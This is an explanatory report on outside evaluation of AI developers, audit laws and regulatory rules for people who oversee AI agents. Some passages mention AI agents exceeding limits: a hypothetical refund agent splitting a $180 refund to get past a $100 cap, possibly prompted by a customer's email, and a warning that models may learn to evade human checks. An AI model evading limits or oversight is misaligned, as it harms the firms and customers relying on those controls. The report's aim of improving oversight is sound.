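Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have editorial independence. But in private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

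Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These positions are compatible with the agreements that followed, so the companies may have made concessions during October. Reuters had heard of such a change at Anthropic by 8 October.

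In spring 2026, METR assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise, so a reader can follow most of the argument.

For a report that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff about how much AI was speeding up its work. They concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR wrote that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating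 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The redacted parts included the analysis of what might stop the acceleration.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. He may be right, but someone who doubts the estimate cannot test it and has to decide whether to trust METR. A second outside team with access to the unredacted evidence could check the work without making that evidence public. McCandlish added that this project had begun well before the embedded evaluations and was separate from them, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will apply the narrower redaction rules it announced in October.

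### Six people and the comparison with bank examiners

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough. In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that a team with an employee's access also receives an employee's volume of documents, so keeping up would take most of its time and some material would go unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, in the same collection, calls the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hopes it becomes standard. Both men consider it better than nothing, but Krell would treat its findings as pilot results.

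The arithmetic supports Krell if the aim is to cover everything. Six people who each worked 150 hours a month and did nothing but read agents' records, at ten minutes per record, would finish 5,400 a month, whereas OpenAI's review of its own agents' past behaviour covered billions of runs. Embedded evaluators therefore have to search with software, which introduces errors of its own. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

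Six people can do much more if they have a specific claim to check. Suppose Anthropic states that a person reviews every serious alert about its internal agents. One evaluator could pick 60 of these alerts at random and look for a review of each. If she found all 60 reviews, she could report with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of serious alerts lacked one. The team could do a few dozen such checks a year, plus some deeper investigations, but it is too small to support a general statement that the company is safe.

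Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In both cases, the institution understands its own risks better than any outsider, and people inside it can spot dangerous decisions earlier. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades.

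The difference in legal power is at least as important. American bank examiners work for a public authority that can demand documents and order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot choose its examiners. METR's six have only the access that Anthropic grants, and Anthropic doesn't have to act on their advice. METR's six do have the advantage of being able to publish, whereas bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. Publicity may be enough to make a company fix an embarrassing problem, but it is weaker when the finding is technical or when the company's rivals do the same.

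Even supervisors with legal power do not always get problems fixed in time. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 under the Federal Reserve's supervision, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also rely on what employees are willing to tell them, so a dispute at OpenAI is relevant to all these arrangements. Around the beginning of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

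Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to such contacts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

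OpenAI says it dismissed all three for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It also told reporters that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its models' architecture to an external safety researcher; its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with that person to disappear.

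The published facts do not show who is right. Some people use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but many use them routinely for private conversation. OpenAI has not published evidence of a leak and may be unable to do so without revealing the secret. The researchers cannot easily prove that their warnings were the cause.

The dispute is partly about architecture, which Anthropic keeps from METR. The three had warned inside OpenAI that new architectures could make models more capable but harder to understand or control. If they are right, a company that doesn't tell evaluators about its architecture may be withholding one of the facts most relevant to their work, though also one of the facts competitors would most like to have.

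The dismissals may make other employees more cautious. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three dismissed employees wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers and warning that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR, but so far it has not. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. The November agreement followed.

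Employees still have to guess what they can safely tell an evaluator. Anthropic gives staff a clearer rule, which is to share everything outside a few named categories. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo protects staff less, because the company selects the interviewees and could often work out who had said something. The private interviews that METR proposed would help, as long as the company did not choose all the interviewees.

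### The White House accord and state laws

All these arrangements are voluntary, as is the accord that the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed at the White House on 29 September. They committed to independent external auditors, internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A promise to have an external auditor is much easier to keep than a promise of employee-level access, so OpenAI can plausibly claim that its November agreements satisfy the accord even if they fall short of Altman's pledge.

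State legislators have tried to make outside checks compulsory or at least more reliable. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. What auditors can conclude will still depend on the standard they use. If they check a developer against its own safety policy, for instance, a company with a modest policy will pass more easily than one with an ambitious policy.

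Two California bills from the 2025–26 session deal with AI auditors. One of them, AB 1405, would in its 2025 text require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before they carry out audits that state law requires. The agency would publish a register and accept reports of misconduct. This would help the retailer find out whether a firm had a history of complaints, but enrolment would not prove that the firm was competent.

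By contrast, an early version of SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Supporters expected private bodies to update their standards faster than a legislature could. The legal protection would also have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. Critics worried that certifiers would compete for developers' business by being lenient, and that injured people would find it harder to win compensation. The legal protection would make lenient certification more harmful, because a company could use even a leniently granted certificate to defend itself in court.

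### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City provides several years of evidence about compulsory audits of AI. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The main calculation compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

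Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group

If a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied. The audit doesn't examine whether the tool selects people who can do the job.

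In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Outsiders cannot tell whether the employers without a report broke the law, because it applies only to tools that largely replace or strongly influence a person's decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with no report may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law.

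New York City did little to check whether companies were complying. It relied mainly on complaints and received two in the first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. Candidates rarely know that software has rejected them, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. The city's enforcement department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

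For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits. They concluded that the law had left key terms unclear, including who counts as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers had largely decided among themselves what it meant.

A law for AI developers could avoid some of these problems more easily. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a regulator could list them and ask each for its audit every year. Deciding which result counts as a failure would be harder. Regulators already had a threshold for hiring, such as 0.8, and the city still did not require it. No accepted threshold exists for the risk that an AI agent escapes its developer's control.

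## What laws and regulators require of those who oversee agents

Laws that require audits of AI developers, like the one in Illinois, do not apply to a retailer that only uses an agent. The retailer's duties depend on its industry and on what the agent does. None of the five sets of rules compared here requires an organisation to appoint a dedicated agent supervisor, but under most of them, it is expected to make people responsible for work that software does.

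Three of the five are binding, so a regulator can penalise a breach. The EU's AI Act covers uses of AI it classes as high-risk. The rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body overseen by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, apply to American brokerage firms. Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes top executives of banks, insurers and other financial firms personally accountable for their areas. The other two, American guidance to banks on model risk and Singapore's framework for AI agents, are advisory.

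| Rules | Must the organisation name someone? | What power must that person have? | What must the organisation record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | It must assign people, but usually need not log their names | To disregard or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| FINRA rules | Yes, a registered supervisor for each type of business | Authority to carry out the firm's supervisory duties | Written procedures and evidence of reviews |
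| British Senior Managers Regime | Yes, and a regulator must approve the person | No listed powers, but enough control to take reasonable steps | A statement of each executive's responsibilities |
| US bank guidance on model risk | Does not cover agents | Does not cover agents | Does not cover agents |
| Singapore's framework | Advises a clear division of responsibility | Advises that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions | Advises logging and monitoring |

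### Which uses count as high-risk in the EU

The AI Act does not define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act covers agents as AI systems and classifies them by what they are for, not by how they work. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones.

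A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety checks, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, the courts, and elections.

Customer refunds are not on the list of high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that answers customers and pays refunds as subject to data protection law and transparency rules, such as telling customers that they are dealing with AI. The retailer's refund agent would become high-risk if it also judged whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. A second agent that screened job applications would also be high-risk, since the European Commission's *Employment* page lists matching and ranking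 applicants as an example.

Software that checks the overseers may also be high-risk, even when the agent they oversee isn't. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists AI systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as high-risk. If the retailer used an AI model to score how carefully each clerk reviewed refunds, it could have more legal duties for that model than for the refund agent.

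The boundaries of the high-risk category do not always follow the size of the possible harm. The Commission published draft guidelines on them in May 2026 and consulted on the draft until 23 June. According to the law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the draft treats systems that price life and health insurance as high-risk, but not systems used only to manage claims. Yet a wrongly refused health insurance claim could hurt a customer far more than a wrongly refused refund for headphones.

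The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Its stated reasons are delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

Under the same regulation, a high-risk system on the market or in use before the relevant date is exempt from these rules unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption is hard to apply to agents because they change often. Moving a recruitment agent to a new model might well be a significant change, but it is less clear whether repeated changes to its instructions would be. The exemption also gives employers a reason to keep an old model after a better one becomes available.

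### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Suppose the retailer has shops in the EU and buys an agent to screen job applications. The provider has to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people whom the retailer assigns must be able to:

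- understand what the agent can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the agent at all;
- intervene, or halt the agent in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The Act qualifies these abilities with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require a person to approve every action.

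The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the retailer's own duties. The retailer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider and the authorities. A large company that breaches these duties could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

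The Act does not require a new post or one overseer per agent, so the retailer could give this work to its existing recruitment manager or share it among several recruiters. But if the manager needed a director's permission to stop the agent, the retailer would have trouble showing that she had authority. It would also have trouble showing that she had support if it gave her hundreds of alerts a month and no time to read them.

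Article 26 of the AI Act has a special rule for banks and other financial institutions that already face internal governance requirements under EU financial law. They meet the Act's monitoring duty by following those requirements, so they do not need a second monitoring system. The rule covers only monitoring, so they must still assign competent people to oversight.

High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires deployers to do the same. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

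These logs might not contain everything an auditor needs. Article 12 mostly concerns what the system does, so a log might show that the agent rejected an applicant but not who reviewed the rejection or how long the review took. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work, and the logs must identify those who confirmed it. A careful employer would record its reviewers in other cases too, because otherwise it may be unable to prove that anyone carried out the oversight it assigned.

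### Oversight afterwards, in real time and continuously

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three forms of oversight that Article 14 may require for agents: review of finished actions, intervention while the agent acts, and continuous monitoring of the whole system.

Review afterwards can correct a mistake only if someone can still undo it. If the recruitment agent ranks an applicant too low, the manager can change the ranking before anyone sees it. Once the agent has sent a rejection, the manager can apologise, but the applicant may have accepted another job. Nannini and colleagues give emails to outsiders, financial transactions and changes to live databases as similar cases. They argue that retrospective oversight is insufficient when an action's irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In those cases the agent needs confirmation before it acts,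 a way to undo the action, or limits on its autonomy that the deployer can adjust.

An agent that has to wait for confirmation could become so slow that its owner removes the check. Nannini and colleagues suggest that software should work out which planned steps depend on the action awaiting approval and let the others continue. The recruitment agent would hold a rejection email and keep the applicant's file open while it went on scheduling interviews with other applicants. After the manager decided, the software would check the held steps against current information, since the employer might have filled the vacancy in the meantime. Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system of this kind meets all their requirements for matching oversight to each action.

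Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* criticises the stop button on similar grounds. An agent that places orders or moves money may have no safe state to return to, and a person may press the button too late. The deletion at PocketOS illustrates why this is a good objection to relying on the button. But Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, which could justify requiring approval before a dangerous action. The Act leaves much to interpretation, however, and according to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

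Some failures happen gradually, with no obvious moment for a person to intervene. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine for a month. It repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the business lost money. An overseer with the power to reverse any sale would still have needed to notice the pattern. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems that people intend to leave largely alone. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to monitor for unexpected performance, which covers this kind of failure in principle, but it doesn't specify how much monitoring is enough.

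*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides oversight a little differently, into auditing afterwards, real-time monitoring and steering. Software developers found steering difficult in practice, but the Act covers it only in general terms, as the ability to intervene in a system's operation.

Another danger, Nannini and colleagues warn, is that a model may have learned to avoid human checks even when its instructions forbid this, either from its training data or from training that rewarded the wrong behaviour. They conclude that oversight has to include limits outside the model. For the retailer, this is a legal argument for the refund cap in its payment system.

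### The overseer as a "liability sponge"

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, published a legal analysis of Article 14 in May 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, she warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who is blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented. She also warns that an organisation may weaken its other safeguards because it has put a person in charge.

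The retailer's refund manager has 418 alerts to review and misses one that leads to a scandal. Her employer can point out that it gave her the alert, the trace and a stop button. On paper she could have prevented the error, but experiments on human attention suggest that most people in her position would miss many such errors. Fink describes such arrangements as setting the human up for failure, according to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026).

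An article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, makes a related argument about negligence, comparing the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. Its example is the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. The law can require pilots to pay attention, but it cannot make them alert when a usually reliable system fails. The comparison is imperfect because airline pilots train for such failures far more than most people who supervise office software.

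Article 26 places its duties on the deployer, so liability for a fine under the AI Act would ordinarily fall on the company and not on the refund manager. She is more likely to lose her job, face a professional penalty or be named in the newspapers. Article 26 may also help a supervisor who oversees a high-risk system without enough time or authority, because she can argue that her employer broke the law before she made a mistake. At the retailer, the recruitment manager could use this defence, but the refund manager could not, because her agent is not high-risk.

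Fink argues that organisations should decide beforehand what oversight is for and give people tasks they can do well. People are not very good at checking the accuracy of a system's output, but they can listen to someone who wants to contest a decision. The refund manager might therefore spend less time on alerts and more on customers who appeal. This would make her job fairer, though it would not help customers who never complain.

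Someone has to be accountable for an agent's failures, because a company could otherwise blame every failure on the agent. But this doesn't justify choosing the person monitoring the agent. Financial regulators have long had to decide how far up an organisation responsibility should go.

### FINRA's supervision rule

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each brokerage firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to ensure compliance with securities law. The firm must give a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed the relevant exams) authority over each type of business it conducts. It must write down its supervisory procedures and keep evidence that a principal has reviewed its transactions. Rule 3120 requires the firm to test these procedures and report the results to senior management at least once a year.

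Suppose a brokerage firm uses an agent to buy and sell shares for customers. Rule 3110 requires the firm to assign every registered employee to a supervisor, but an agent is not a registered employee, so this part of the rule does not require the firm to assign it one. Its trades still fall under the principal responsible for that business. If the agent makes unsuitable trades, the firm cannot defend itself by saying that no person made them.

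FINRA's annual oversight report of December 2025 discussed AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The relevant section, FINRA's *GenAI*, states that the rules are technologically neutral and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. On 27 January 2026 FINRA published a post on agents, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which describes agents that analyse markets and execute trades with varying levels of human oversight. The risks include agents acting beyond their intended authority and lacking human judgement, according to a summary of the post by the law firm Orrick, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA also asks firms for feedback to inform future guidance.

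These publications add no new rules, but AI agents change the work needed to meet existing obligations. For example, a principal who used to supervise 10 traders may now have to supervise software that trades all night. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that clear limits on agents' authority, strong logging and the ability to audit were emerging as basic expectations, but that formal rule changes had yet to appear. The law firm Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* claims that a firm's obligations "shift materially" once AI can take action. This overstates the legal change, which the law firm has a reason to stress because it sells advice on such obligations.

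FINRA's rules require a firm to keep many records of its business, for six years where no other period applies, but do not specify that it must keep an agent's full trace. A broker that kept only the records of completed trades could therefore prove what its agent bought but not why, which would make it hard to show that a principal's review was reasonable.

### American guidance on model risk

Banks have long used statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk that such models are wrong or that staff misuse them. The guidance advised banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have people who did not build a model test it. It defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, a definition that poorly fits an agent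 that reads a complaint and decides what to do about it.

In April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text with revised guidance, which excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast. The guidance can still apply to part of an agent's work. If a bank's agent consults a statistical credit score before it answers a customer, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent's decision about how to use the score.

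Banks still need controls over their agents despite the exclusion. General American standards for safe banking call for internal controls that suit a bank's size and activities, with clear lines of authority and responsibility, but they don't require a named person for each agent. A bank could also choose to apply the old methods to its agents.

### Personal accountability in Britain

Under the Senior Managers Regime, the most senior people in a British financial firm need a regulator's approval before they take up their posts. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area an executive is responsible for, the regulator can act against that executive personally, but it has to show that the executive failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken.

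This partly addresses the problem of the liability sponge. It places responsibility on people who can hire staff, delay a launch or pay for a better monitor, and it judges them by how they ran their area, not by whether they spotted a particular error. In 2023 one of the regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly, including checking the supplier's assurances that it was ready. It did not expect him to have found the software faults himself. An executive who accepted a vendor's claim that its agent was safe could face similar criticism.

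Junior staff are only partly protected. Most employees of these firms must also follow basic conduct rules, such as acting with due skill and care, so a British bank could still blame the person who missed the alert.

The regime also limits delegation. A senior manager who delegates a responsibility must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and must oversee how that person carries it out. She can let an agent process complaints, but she remains responsible for them. At a large bank, she cannot read the agent's traces herself, so in practice she needs someone to supervise the agent for her. Of the binding rules, this one comes closest to requiring an agent supervisor, though that person could have other duties.

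In a 2022 discussion paper, British regulators asked whether firms should have to give a senior manager a separate responsibility for AI. Most respondents did not think this would help, according to the regulators' 2023 summary. Many of the replies came from the financial industry, which would have had to bear the cost, and the replies predate the widespread use of agents. The Prudential Regulation Authority does expect banks that use their own models to calculate capital to make a senior manager responsible for managing model risk. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it suits agents better than the American definition of 2011 did.

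### Singapore's framework for agents

Of the five texts, only Singapore's framework of January 2026 was written specifically for agents. Nannini and colleagues call it the first national framework of its kind. It is voluntary, but organisations remain liable under Singapore's ordinary laws for what their agents do.

The framework covers limiting an agent's risks before launch, making people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and the responsibilities of users. It advises organisations to divide responsibility among senior decision-makers, the teams that build or run agents, security staff and users, so it does not call for a single agent supervisor. The retailer could follow it by having a director approve the agent's purpose, the refund manager set its limits and IT control its access, as long as each knew which decisions were theirs.

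The framework also advises requiring human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It says approval can become a habit, so it recommends training overseers to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight works. The EU's Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system, but it does not require the deployer to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A company that planted known errors among its alerts, as the retailer's auditor did, would be following Singapore's voluntary advice and doing more than any of the binding rules require.

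## What the new roles take over from compliance and audit, and what they do not

When a retailer makes its refund manager an agent supervisor and trains an internal auditor to examine AI, it still has a compliance department, a risk manager, an IT security team and a data protection officer. Some of these people were checking refunds before the retailer started using the agent. The new roles take over part of that work and duplicate part of it. Some tasks have to stay with other people, because a supervisor or auditor who did them would be judging their own decisions.

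### Six functions and what changes for each

Compliance staff used to read a few of the clerks' refunds each month to check that the refunds followed consumer law. The supervisor can take over the daily checking, because she has the traces and the monitor's alerts. If compliance keeps reading its own sample, the two will often look for the same errors. Compliance could instead look for what she is likely to overlook, such as a legal ground for a refund that her mandate leaves out. She can't decide whether the mandate is lawful, because she wrote it.

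A risk manager compares dangers across the company and advises the directors on how much loss to accept. The supervisor can supply her agent's error rate and the most it could lose in a day, but if she set the acceptable loss, she could put it just above whatever her agent loses. She also sees only one agent. If the retailer's refund, purchasing and recruitment agents all use the same model, a faulty update could affect all three on the same day, and someone has to look across departments to notice this.

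IT security watches for stolen passwords and unusual access, so an alert about a strange tool call could go to security, to the supervisor or to both. An opinion piece in SC Media, a security trade publication, compares many companies' agents to a new employee with unrestricted access and no manager. The supervisor takes over deciding what access the work requires, but someone else has to grant it. *The Agentic Opportunity*, by KPMG and The Institute of Internal Auditors Singapore, calls the people who do this "entitlement gatekeepers". They decide who may let an agent carry out transactions or reach sensitive databases.

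The data protection officer checks that the retailer uses personal information lawfully. The supervisor takes over little of this work beyond keeping an up-to-date list of the data her agent reads. Because the traces she monitors contain personal data, she shouldn't have the final say on who may read them or how long the retailer keeps them.

Line management changes most, because the supervisor assigns, checks and corrects the agent's work. ITPro reports that AI tools and agents are concentrating accountability in fewer employees. At the refund desk, one manager now answers for 20,000 decisions a month, where each clerk used to answer for his own. If the retailer gave her a specialist to help, both might read the same cases. If their jobs depended on the agent, neither would be a good judge of whether to keep it.

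The AI auditor is a specialist within the existing internal audit function who takes over tests that a general auditor may not know how to run, such as repeating a case 25 times or planting errors. The AI auditor's access tests may duplicate those of the IT auditors. An AI auditor who chooses the agent's limits or runs its monitor can't then give assurance on that work.

| Function | What the new role duplicates | What it takes over | What it cannot hold |
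|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Reading refunds for breaches of law or policy | The daily watch for breaches | Deciding whether the supervisor's own mandate is lawful |
| Risk management | Listing what the agent could get wrong | Measuring the agent's errors and possible losses | Setting the loss that the company accepts |
| IT security | Responding to alerts about unusual access | Stating what access the work requires | Granting that access |
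| Data protection | Recording which personal data the agent reads | Keeping that record up to date | Approving the supervisor's own use of traces |
| Line management | Reading cases, if a specialist and a manager share the work | Assigning, checking and correcting the agent's work | Judging whether the company still needs the agent and its supervisor |
| Internal audit | Access tests that IT auditors already run | Repeated runs, planted errors and tests of the monitor | Designing controls that the auditor will later test |

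Many organisations already combine some of these jobs. The *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit*, from the IIA's research arm, the Internal Audit Foundation, surveyed the heads of internal audit at 373 organisations. Of these, 86% were responsible for something besides audit. Fraud investigation was the most common (47%), 34% ran risk management for the whole organisation, and 27% were responsible for compliance. An AI auditor whose boss also runs compliance can't independently report that compliance missed the agent's unlawful refusals.

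Reporting lines protect auditors better. In the same survey, 85% of audit heads reported to an audit committee, a board or a similar body on matters such as the audit plan and their own pay. The figure was 95% in financial services and 67% in the public sector. But for day-to-day matters, audit heads at listed companies mostly report to the chief financial officer, who may have backed the refund agent because it saves money.

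### A $180 refund in two payments

*Building Defensible Speed With AI Agents* (Mellendorf, Minard and Tomei, 2026) describes an agent that approves a refund, confirms it to the customer and closes the case before anyone has looked at it. Mellendorf, Minard and Tomei write for Crowe, which sells advice on such agents. Suppose this happens at the retailer before any auditor has tested for split payments. A customer returns a $180 coffee machine, and the agent refunds it in two payments of $90. The payment system accepts both because its $100 cap applies to each payment, not to the whole order.

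At first, perhaps nobody notices it. The payment system has rejected nothing, so it raises no alert. The finance team finds the same two payments in the bank's records and the retailer's own. The supervisor's monitor would catch the case only if it added up the payments on each order, and whoever wrote the monitor's rules may have copied the limit from the payment system. In this example, the weekly report on customers with several refunds shows the payments six days later, and the refund manager looks into them.

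The manager can stop the agent by suspending it, and IT security can stop it by cancelling its password. It does little harm if both act, provided that someone moves the waiting customers to the clerks. But each might assume that the other has acted. The retailer could let either of them stop the agent and let only the manager restart it, once IT has confirmed that the cap works.

Both functions would also investigate. The manager wants to know whether her instructions were unclear, and security wants to know whether the customer's email told the agent to split the payment, which would make this an attack. She will want to rewrite the instructions that evening, but security will want everything left unchanged until it has copied the evidence. Copying the evidence first lets both do what they need. At a company where the head of audit also investigates fraud, the audit team might join the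 investigation and later have to test the fix for a fault it had diagnosed itself.

The retailer could easily end up with nobody searching for earlier cases. The manager is busy preventing the next split payment, security stops investigating once it has ruled out an attack, and compliance handles the cases that others send it. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* suggests that a company's legal department help define roles and escalation paths beforehand. At the retailer, this could mean giving the search to the manager and having compliance check that she looked far enough back. Suppose she finds 34 split refunds over six months, 27 of which a clerk would have approved. The other seven, totalling $1,050, went to customers with no valid claim.

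Compliance, with legal advice, should decide whom to tell, since the manager has a reason to keep the matter quiet. The 27 customers received what the retailer owed them and don't need a letter. The retailer might want its money back from the other seven, but recovering it could be difficult. Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) notes that American law distinguishes actual authority, which a company gives its agent, from apparent authority, which the company's conduct leads outsiders to believe the agent has. This agent had no actual authority to pay $180, but the retailer had put it in charge of refunds, and customers could not have known about the limit. The retailer would probably need other grounds for recovering the money, such as proof that a customer had lied.

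A retailer would not normally have to tell a regulator about an overpaid refund, but a bank might have to if its agent moved customers' money without authority. If the agent had also sent one customer's details to another, the data protection officer would have to decide whether to notify the authorities. Compliance and data protection might then both write to the same customer, so they should agree on one letter.

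The manager corrects the mandate so that the limit applies to each order, and IT makes the same change in the payment system. She then reruns past cases before restarting the agent. To raise the limit at the same time, she needs the risk manager's agreement.

Some months later, the internal auditor tests the correction. He tries two payments of $60 on one order, which should now fail without a clerk's approval. He also tries a $60 refund and a $50 voucher on the same order, because the manager may have fixed only the method the agent used. She tested the correction before the restart, but he is also checking whether the retailer can rely on her tests.

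### The Debevoise case for employee controls

Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argue that companies should govern agents by adapting the controls they already use for employees. They point out that giving work to an agent does not reduce a company's legal obligations, and that regulators increasingly expect firms to deal with unauthorised actions, mishandled data and poor supervision. Baker McKenzie similarly reads a California statute as rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability.

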